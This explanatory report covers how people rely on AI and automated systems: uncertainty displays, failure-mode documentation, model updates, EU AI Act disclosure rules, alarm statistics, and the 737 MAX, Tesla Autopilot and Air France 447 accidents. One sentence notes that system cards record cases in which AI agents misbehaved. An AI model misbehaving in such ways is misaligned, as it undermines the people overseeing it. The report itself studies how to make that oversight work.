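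People relied on answers containing "fairly sure" more than on those containing "pretty sure", though most speakers would struggle to say which is stronger. They relied on answers containing "I would answer it's" as often as on those containing "fairly sure", even though the first phrase doesn't express any level of confidence. A developer who wants a phrase to convey a 70% chance of being right therefore has to test it on users.

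A language model's usual explanations don't always convey the uncertainty in its internal probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants answers and explanations from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants did not see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. When they read the models' usual explanations, participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the internal confidence did.

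Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both problems shrank when the explanations' wording matched the model's internal confidence.

The size of the overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who expected the accuracy they were used to seeing on easier questions would have overestimated the models even if nothing else misled them. The effect of length is harder to explain by the choice of questions.

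### Where the doubt appears

A single score for a long answer does not show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of displaying uncertainty with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with a language model's help. One group saw a score for the whole response, another a score for each reasoning step, another uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth no uncertainty information. Half the model's answers were wrong, and participants could check them by following links or searching the web.

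None of the displays made participants' answers significantly more accurate. Highlighting words made participants agree with the model more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% without any display. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the model was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. Because half the model's answers were wrong, the extra correct answers and the extra mistakes roughly cancelled out.

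Scores for each step had a different effect, reducing how often people checked the answers without changing how often they agreed with the model. People clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people found the display clear enough to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. That would be a problem if the scores were overconfident, because people might miss outside evidence of the error.

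The display can only be as useful as the system's ability to tell when it is wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out and places it. They showed 210 people recorded moves by GPT-4.1, only about 36% of which were right, and asked whether they would accept each move or step in. Each person saw one version of the AI's messages:

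| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with doubt added to some wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with doubt added when the AI was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers added expressions of doubt to the messages for about half the wrong moves and none of the right ones, people did nearly as well as when they could see the board. But the researchers could do this only because they already knew which moves were wrong.

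A real system would have to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, and in this study that estimate was poor. The AI was wrong on 69% of the moves it expressed doubt about, hardly more than the 64% it got wrong overall. When it expressed doubt about a correct move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly targeted doubt can do more harm than good. Their participants judged recordings and could not ask the AI questions, which might have settled some of the doubtful cases in live use.

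### Choosing from a list

The prediction sets described in the previous section list more answers when the model is less certain. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage guarantee. Unlike a fixed length, the length of a conformal set gives people some indication of how hard the case is.

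Dongping Zhang, Jessica Hullman and colleagues compared such sets with simpler displays in an image-labelling experiment, also published in 2024. For easy images, people did no better with the sets than with the AI's single best guess or its top few guesses, and sometimes did worse. The sets, especially short ones, helped most with images unlike those in the AI's training data, even though the coverage guarantee does not hold for such images.

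People may also ignore a set when they should not. In another 2024 study, Eleni Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people did better on average when they had to choose an answer from the set than when they could choose any answer. But a strict rule would be dangerous in the earlier example of the lump, where the set left out cancer. A doctor confined to the set could not have given the right diagnosis even if she had recognised the cancer.

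### What explanations add

An explanation might help people judge an answer by showing how the AI reached it, but it may also make the answer more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive reviews with an AI's help. Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Their accuracy improved because the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own only 51%. The same increase in acceptance would not have helped if the AI had been no more accurate than its users.

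In a test with nine people, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction of someone's income. They hoped people would notice when no fact contributed strongly and become more cautious. Instead, people used the AI about equally often at every level of confidence, as they did when shown neither the score nor the chart. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

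Explanations did help in the experiment with uninhabited vehicles. Tatasciore and colleagues gave the students a display showing the aid's calculations for each vehicle, including the conditions used in them, such as rain. If the aid had left out rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, and a student could see the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. Sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and students took about a second less to make correct decisions.

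Most of that improvement came from students accepting correct advice more often, with the rate rising from about 86% to 91%. They rejected 73% of wrong advice with the display and 72% without it. They seem to have used the display mainly to reassure themselves that the advice was sound, rather than to find errors.

The precise descriptions in the puzzle experiment were better at helping people catch errors. They cut the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without reducing the acceptance of right ones, although they did not mention confidence. A person who asked for one piece and read a description of another could see at once that something was wrong. Checking the aid's calculations took the students much more effort.

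People do not always look for the features of an explanation that indicate whether an answer is right. Gor and colleagues examined 57 features of the explanations in the trivia tournament. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best predictors of a correct answer, but players tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Only the use of specific evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices. In one round, an AI with 95% confidence agreed with a team's answer, and another with 80% confidence disagreed. The players switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the text of the question.

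## Documenting when and how a system fails

Operators see confidence scores and explanations with each output. They can also learn in advance where a system tends to fail, if someone has found the pattern and described it in terms they can use.

### From a warning to a failure mode

A failure mode is a recurrent way in which a system goes wrong. To act on one, an operator needs to know the condition that brings it about, the error that follows, how often it happens, how to recognise the condition and what to do. Here is an invented entry for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms:

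| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The woman has had surgery on the breast |
| Error | The software leaves cancers near the scar unmarked |
| Rate | In testing it missed 24 of 80 such cancers (30%, with a plausible range of 21% to 41%), compared with 100 of 1,000 other cancers (10%) |
| How to recognise it | Surgery in the patient's record, or a scar or metal clips on the image |
| What to do | Search the image before displaying the marks, compare it with earlier examinations, and have a second radiologist read it whatever the risk score |

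The rates in the entry are shares of cancers, but a radiologist doesn't know which women have cancer. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 examinations after surgery show cancer, compared with 5 in every 1,000 others. The software will then leave about 3 cancers unmarked per 1,000 examinations after surgery and 0.5 per 1,000 otherwise. That is a sixfold difference, compared with a threefold difference between the entry's rates, so a good entry would also give the number of cancers left unmarked per 1,000 examinations.

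Many products carry only a general warning that they may make mistakes. In radiology, that warning applies equally to every image, so it gives a radiologist no reason to search one more carefully than another. Students in Skitka's flying task had a similar warning and still followed most of their aid's wrong directives. Google PAIR's guide for designers, *Set the right expectations*, advises clarifying an AI's limitations, especially when the stakes are high. A general warning arguably follows this advice, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to check.

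*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested more specific descriptions, which tell people how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases. In experiments with 225 people on fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds, these "behaviour descriptions" could make people's decisions more accurate. They helped people notice the AI's failures and led them to rely on it more where it did better than they did.

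### How developers find the patterns

The simplest method is to divide test cases into subgroups and compare the system's accuracy in each. This finds only failure patterns linked to information in the records. A developer whose test images lack surgical histories, for example, cannot discover the problem with scars this way.

Developers can also have a program search for weak subgroups. A decision tree, for example, splits the cases by whichever feature best separates errors from correct outputs, then splits each group again. One branch might contain women with both dense breast tissue and previous surgery. Besmira Nushi and colleagues used such trees in 2018 to help engineers debug AI systems.

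A search through many subgroups will also turn up patterns that are not real. Suppose a system is right 94% of the time in each of 100 subgroups, and the developer tests 50 cases from each. By chance alone, about eight subgroups will show an accuracy of 88% or less. Developers therefore need to confirm each apparent weakness on new cases before warning anyone about it.

Incident logs can reveal failures under conditions that nobody thought to test, but they contain only errors that someone noticed and reported. They also rarely record how often the system handled the same condition correctly, so they can show that a failure mode exists but not its rate.

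Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to anticipate failures. They list the parts of a system or the steps in a process, and ask how each could fail and what would follow. They commonly score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to set priorities. A missed cancer might score 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, giving a product of 216. The product is only a rough guide, because a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4. For an AI system, the list may be more useful than the scores, since it can include failures outside the model, such as a technician uploading the wrong earlier image.

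### Where they record them

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, limitations and performance across different groups. Developers of large language models now publish system cards, which also cover safeguards and safety tests, including cases in which AI agents misbehaved. System cards can run to hundreds of pages and are more useful to researchers and regulators than to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

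In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues designed a "model facts" label, a one-page document for clinicians who use a medical model. It includes directions for use and warnings about when not to use the model. Makers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they designed the system. A system can still fail under those conditions.

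### Error boundaries that people can learn

Operators also work out failure patterns for themselves, and some patterns are much easier to learn than others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. To study how people learn this boundary, they had workers on an online platform play a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective.

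An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. If Marvin was right 80% of the time, accepting every recommendation would earn (0.8 × 4) − (0.2 × 16) = 0 cents on average. The experimenters assigned the true answers at random, so workers could not learn to do the task themselves and could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

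One worker's record shows how this happened. Marvin was wrong about all small circles. The worker first learned to reject small red circles, then made mistakes on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. After about 45 rounds, the worker made few mistakes.

Workers earned more when one rule, such as "red squares", described Marvin's errors than when it took two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible rules to consider.

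The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin made errors only on objects that fitted the rule, workers improved with practice, even if it got some of those objects right. In another version, where it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, workers hardly improved, and only about half of their choices were the best ones. This may be partly because accepting Marvin's answer on the other objects was still the best choice but earned only (0.85 × 4) − (0.15 × 16) = 1 cent on average, with frequent losses.

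Most real systems, like the aid in the checking example, are closer to this last version, since they make some errors in ordinary cases and get many unusual ones right. Documenting the pattern of errors is most useful for these systems because operators are least likely to discover it on their own. Bansal and colleagues also recommend considering the error boundary when choosing a model, and accepting slightly lower accuracy if the errors are much easier to predict.

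### Updates that move the boundary

An operator who has learned where a system makes errors may have to learn it again after an update. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Unless someone tells her about the change, she will keep trusting its predictions for them.

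They tested this in the Marvin game by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. When the update removed errors without adding new ones, workers earned more than they would have without it. When it introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously got right, they earned less than with the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn a new pattern.

The same thing can happen with the aid in the checking example, where a check costs 1 and catches 80% of errors, and an undetected error costs 50. Suppose an update raises its accuracy in the 100 unusual cases from 60% to 85% but lowers it in the 900 ordinary cases from 98% to 97%:

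| | Before update | After update |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| Total cost if the operator checks only unusual cases | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Lowest possible total cost | 1,400 | 1,420 |

If she keeps checking only the unusual cases, the more accurate aid costs 200 more. Even if she learns about the change and switches to the new best policy of checking everything, she ends up slightly worse off. The aid makes fewer errors, but more of them are in cases she could previously accept unchecked.

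Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

They trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The larger sample always produced a better model, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Developers can raise it by giving extra weight during training to cases that the old model got right:

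training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ makes new errors less likely but can reduce accuracy. In these experiments, some improvement in compatibility reduced accuracy very little, while high compatibility reduced it more. A developer who chooses to accept new errors can at least announce them. Every failure-mode entry should also include the system version it describes, so that operators know when the entry may be out of date.

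### What disclosed limitations did in a skin-cancer study

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, May 2026) gives reason to doubt that advance information achieves much. The study recruited 418 people, in a sample designed to represent the UK population, to judge an AI that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. Each person saw 15 cases, each with a photograph, the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the AI, and a map of the areas that most influenced its prediction.

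The participants first went through one of five versions of the onboarding:

| Version | What people saw |
|---|---|
| Low information | No examples |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
| Limitations | The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction |

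The researchers also divided the cases into five packages of 15, with different mixes of right and wrong predictions, and assigned each person to one. For every case, people rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. To encourage care, the researchers offered a bonus for the best estimates of the AI's accuracy. Ventura and colleagues then measured how far the ratings were from six benchmarks of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases that person had seen.

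Only the disclosure of limitations reliably affected this distance. People who saw the limitations differed from the low-information group on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. Confident and unconfident examples had indistinguishable effects. None of the versions reliably changed scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the AI once the researchers controlled for people's existing attitudes.

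People who saw the disclosure trusted the predictions more on average, at 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the low-information group. Perhaps they saw the developers' frankness as a good sign. Whether the extra trust improved calibration depends on the benchmark, and Ventura and colleagues describe the differences between the two groups as inconsistent.

The package of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the benchmarks, and the onboarding explained about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people meet matter more than what they learn beforehand. But part of the difference comes from the method. Most of the benchmarks varied between packages, so the packages would have explained some of the variation even if everyone had given every case the same rating. In the raw trust ratings, the package explained 6.4% of the variation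 and the onboarding about 5.4%.

People also showed no steady improvement over the 15 cases. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this trend was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the onboarding. The researchers could not fit a reliable statistical model of how calibration itself changed over time. The lack of learning is unsurprising because participants did not find out which predictions were right, whereas workers in the Marvin game found out after every decision.

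Practice can help people who have an independent way of noticing errors. In *Measuring User’s Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han (2026) reports that people became better at judging a translation system with practice, especially if they knew some of the original language. They relied mainly on superficial signs of error, which would not help them notice a mistranslation that reads well.

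The skin-cancer study is also a weak test of failure-mode entries. The demonstration showed that the AI could be unstable, but it did not give an error rate, identify which of the 15 cases were at risk or suggest what to do about them. People rated the predictions without having to accept or reject them, so the study cannot show whether the disclosure would have changed anyone's decisions.

### A failure mode that pilots had never heard of

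Before the first of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had not told pilots about a failure mode that contributed to both. The failure mode was in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was conventional flight-control software rather than AI. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air. It used only one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. Pilots could stop it with two switches that cut power to the motor controlling the stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration.

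Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already had a procedure for. In September 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption without simulating the other warnings that a faulty sensor could cause. In both accidents, the pilots also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia experienced the failure, used the switches and landed safely. In the aircraft's log, they recorded the conflicting readings but not the shaking column or the procedure they had used. The next day the same aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed the incomplete log entry among the contributing factors, because it left the mechanics and the next crew without information they needed.

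The FAA then issued an emergency order that described the faulty sensor, the signs of the failure and the procedure. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same failure and cut power to the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. This time the pilots had a description of the failure, but they could not complete the procedure in those conditions.

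Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to limit how often it could push the nose down, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends that designers who depart from an established design philosophy explain the change clearly to existing users. Explaining MCAS to pilots this way would have helped, but it is much better to remove a dangerous failure mode than to document it.

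### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla told drivers about the limits of Autopilot, which can steer a car and control its speed but needs a driver who is watching the road. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in Florida in 2016, a lorry turned across the car's path and the system failed to distinguish its white trailer from the bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Tesla's manual recommended the steering function for limited-access roads, but the NTSB found that the car allowed drivers to use it on other roads, including the one where the crash happened.

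Even people who knew the limits could forget them. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, who tested Autopilot in the weeks before the crash. He became "so comfortable under Autopilot" that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls, though he knew this was not a recommended use.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later examined nearly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. It found that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes, and concluded that Autopilot's design was "not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement". These counts do not show whether Autopilot made crashes more or less common overall, which would require a comparison with similar driving without it.

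In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and updated their software remotely. The update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on the steering function, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. According to Kahn and colleagues, Tesla provided written notes that drivers could easily ignore, required no training, and let drivers opt out of some of the safety features.

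In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, after more crashes involving cars that had received it. The effect of the changes was still unclear when Kahn and colleagues wrote in November 2024. Even drivers who read nothing else about the system see its name, and in December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" in its marketing was misleading.

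Autopilot also shows why the last part of a failure-mode entry matters. Drivers told to stay alert have to watch a process where very little happens, which Bainbridge observed people cannot do for long. Preventing drivers from turning on the steering function on unsuitable roads would not depend on their attention.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will make some of this documentation compulsory for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine, employment and policing. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must supply clear and complete instructions to deployers, the organisations or people that use the systems. The instructions must cover:

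- the system's intended purpose and the accuracy that users can expect
- any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse
- where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people
- measures to help people oversee the system and interpret its outputs
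- changes to the system that the provider had planned when it was first assessed

For the mammography software, these rules would require the provider to disclose any known effect of surgery on accuracy. They do not explicitly require an error rate for each condition, or instructions on how to recognise the condition and respond. The deployer will often be a hospital, so the information may reach a manager but not the radiologist.

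Article 13 does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as employment and credit assessment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group, so the later date would apply to the mammography software. The Act's high-risk rules will not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which come under separate legislation.

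The EU originally planned to apply the first set of rules in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards intended for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

The requirements for medical software could still change. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Commission may limit the AI Act's application where other laws contain similar rules for AI. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that a separate reform could remove medical devices from the Act.

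### Unread documents and unlisted failures

Operators may not read this documentation. Many drivers probably skipped the notes on Tesla's update, and a radiologist with a full list of patients has little time for a system card. Reading is not always enough either. Nearly all participants in the skin-cancer study passed its attention checks, yet the onboarding had only a small effect on them.

But an entry can be useful even if the operator never reads it. A hospital that knows about the problem with scars can automatically send every post-surgical examination to two radiologists. A designer can have the software display the entry when the patient's record mentions surgery, and a trainer can turn it into a practice case. Each needs the condition and the error rate, which a general warning does not provide.

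Operators also need few entries. With the costs in the checking example, a check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2.5%. A condition that raises the chance from 2% to 40% therefore changes what the operator should do, and she needs to know about it. A condition that raises it from 0.5% to 1% does not, so its entry belongs in a technical file.

A harder objection to answer is that developers cannot list failures nobody has found. Article 13 covers only "known and foreseeable" circumstances, and a long list may even lead users to assume that anything missing from it is safe. Developers can reduce this danger by stating which conditions they tested as well as which caused problems. A radiologist who learns that the tests included no women with breast implants has reason to be careful with these patients, even if no one has documented a failure.

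An incident log can also give a rough idea of how much is missing from the list. Under a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on Alan Turing's wartime work, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is approximately

kinds of failure seen exactly once ÷ all failures recorded

If a log contains 60 failures and 12 of them are the only examples of their kind, there is about a 20% chance that the next failure will be of a kind not in the log. This estimate assumes that future failures arise under the same conditions as past ones, and that people notice and report each kind equally well. After a software update or a move to a new hospital, the true chance could be much higher.

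## Warning the operator while a failure is happening

Operators who know where a system tends to fail still have to recognise when it is failing. This is easy when the screen goes blank or the autopilot disconnects with a loud tone, but harder in a silent failure, when the system keeps running and its output looks normal.

### Silent failures

After the antenna cable on the *Royal Majesty* separated, the GPS receiver kept supplying positions. The display format determines the number of digits, so a poor estimate can look as precise as a good one. Fluent writing can hide errors in the same way. A person who is guessing often hesitates or becomes vague, but a language model can give an invented court case a plausible name, date and page number as easily as cite a real one. Operators who treat polish as a sign of care, which works fairly well with colleagues, get no warning of these errors.

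Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied silent failures in a simulated car that steered and controlled its speed while the driver supervised. Each of the 48 drivers encountered six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The car did not respond to the hazards or warn the driver. Drivers failed to take over in 14.5% of the events analysed.

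Some drivers saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, and others saw a green line showing its planned path. The remaining drivers saw both displays or neither. In principle, a driver could notice that a pedestrian had no box or that the line ran through him. The boxes improved drivers' ratings of their own awareness, though drivers who saw both displays rated theirs lower than those who saw only the boxes. The planned path raised trust by about 16 points, and trust ratings averaged 46 across the study. Because the car was failing every few minutes, the increase in trust was not obviously an improvement.

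None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, but with 12 drivers per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The analysis suggests that the displays helped indirectly by improving awareness. A missing box is a weak warning because it can be noticed only after seeing the pedestrian, by which time the driver no longer needs the warning.

These drivers had practised with a silent failure beforehand, so they knew what to expect. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) likewise included a silent failure in every automated drive, with the car heading towards a motorcycle. Drivers who go months without a failure would probably do worse.

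### Flagging doubtful outputs

A system that can recognise unfamiliar inputs, for example by measuring their distance from its training data, can flag them for the operator. Suppose the aid from the earlier example, which makes 18 errors in 900 ordinary cases and 40 in 100 unusual ones, flags every unusual case and nothing else. Even with this perfect detection of unusual cases, 60 of the 100 flagged outputs are correct.

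The flag's wording therefore matters, because the operator will find "error" wrong more often than not, while "unlike the training cases, check before accepting" will always be accurate. With either wording, she gets no warning of the 18 errors in ordinary cases.

### The arithmetic of alarms

Now suppose that a warning catches 80% of the aid's errors but also sounds for 10% of its correct outputs. Developers then improve the aid until it makes only 2 errors in 1,000 cases, and leave the warning as it was:

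| Per 1,000 cases | 58 errors | 2 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about wrong outputs | 46.4 | 1.6 |
| Warnings about right outputs | 94.2 | 99.8 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 33% | 1.6% |
| Share of other outputs that are wrong | 1.3% | 0.04% |

The warning is just as good at detecting errors as before, but the operator has much less reason to believe it. The general rule is

odds that a warning is right = (share of errors caught ÷ share of correct outputs flagged) × odds of an error

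If a system warns of 80% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, a warning multiplies the odds of an error by eight. When errors become rarer, the odds of an error after a warning fall unless the false-alarm rate falls too.

In the earlier checking example, where a check costs 1 and an error costs 50, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 2.5%. Before the improvement, the operator should check every flagged output and accept the rest, which costs about 1,185 in total, compared with 1,400 for checking only the unusual cases. After the improvement, she should ignore the warning, because responding to it costs about 137 and ignoring it costs 100. Responding to a warning that is false more than 98% of the time would make sense only if an error cost more than about 79.

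Developers could make the warning less sensitive, but in the signal detection model described earlier, a warning with the same ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones would then have to miss about 88% of errors to be right one time in three again. Keeping a warning credible as a system improves requires a better detector, not just a new threshold.

### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the problem to designers who set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible.

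An operator also has to decide what to infer when no alarm sounds. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when none does. False alarms generally reduce compliance, and missed events generally reduce reliance. With the improved aid, it is sensible for an operator to ignore the alarms but still assume that all is well when there are none.

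The evidence on how strongly people react to unreliable warnings is mixed. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored sound cues about road hazards whether or not the cues were fairly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often whether false alarms were more or less frequent. In another study, false alarms had a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

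### Declining to answer

A warning leaves the doubtful answer on the screen, where it may still influence the operator. The system could instead withhold its answer and pass the case to a person. The MASAI trial used a milder approach, in which the AI's risk scores determined which mammograms went to two radiologists.

Whether withholding helps depends on how much a wrong answer misleads people. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of a certain kind of case on her own, 90% when she sees a right answer from the AI and 45% when she sees a wrong one. If the AI is right in 60% of these cases, showing its answers makes her right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 45% = 72% of the time. She does better without them. In general, the AI should withhold its answer when its chance of being right is below

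(accuracy alone − accuracy after a wrong answer) ÷ (accuracy after a right answer − accuracy after a wrong answer)

In this example the threshold is 30 ÷ 45, or about 67%. If the doctor also found these cases hard and was right only 50% of the time on her own, the threshold would fall to about 11%, and the AI should nearly always answer. Developers therefore can't choose a good threshold by testing the AI alone.

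Withholding answers also takes up staff time, and the system must show clearly when it has withheld one. If a program leaves a mammogram unmarked because it could not analyse the image, a radiologist may assume that it found nothing suspicious.

### Air France 447

An aircraft cannot simply stop working in mid-flight, but its designers can make it degrade in stages, giving up some functions and keeping others, and display the mode it is in. This helps only if the crew can tell what has failed and what still works.

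On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

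The computers had detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, but no message identified this as the cause. The cockpit display listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and its messages quickly replaced one another as their priorities changed. Reading them took the pilots' attention away from the aircraft's path. The crew had noticed the underlying problem, since one pilot said "we've lost the speeds" within 11 seconds. But they never connected it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and no message directed them to that procedure.

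The mode was also unclear. A message indicated that protections were lost, although some remained. Apart from a red flag beside the speed scale, the displays did not show which had been lost. The BEA thinks the pilot at the controls may still have believed the aircraft could not stall.

The pilot raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded briefly twice and later continuously for 54 seconds, but nobody on board mentioned a stall. In the mode the aircraft was in, moderate turbulence could set off brief stall warnings when there was little danger. Other crews who had lost their airspeed readings had also tended to dismiss the warning as false.

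The warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

Kahn and colleagues attribute the crash to both human error and poor system design, including the flurry of alerts. The BEA also describes weaknesses in training and in how the crew worked together, so clearer messages might not have prevented the crash. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter, overturning their 2023 acquittal. According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), both companies said they would appeal.

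### Asking the driver to take over

In conditionally automated cars, the driver may do other things until the car signals her to take over. In the simulator used for *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the signal was three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen. The car was travelling at 100 km/h, which is about 140 metres in five seconds. In that time, a driver has to look up, work out what is happening and act.

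Warning the operator earlier gives her more time to respond, but it also produces more false alarms. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that a danger may disappear after an early alert, which can make drivers less likely to comply with the next one.

Simulator studies may make taking over look easier than it is. In the experiment with the three beeps, and in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. On a real motorway, a driver might have been watching a film for an hour before the request came.

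Two simulator experiments at Ulm University in Germany, published in 2019, tracked trust before and after requests to take over driving. In the first, 31 people repeatedly rated their trust in an automated car from 1 to 7. Their average rating fell from 5.5 to 5.3 after a request, then returned to 5.5 as the car drove on without problems. It fell again after a second request near the end and had not recovered by the last rating.

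About half of these people also experienced a malfunction, in which the car signalled a fault, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 but soon returned to 5.7. By the end of the main drive, their trust did not differ significantly from that of people who had no malfunction.

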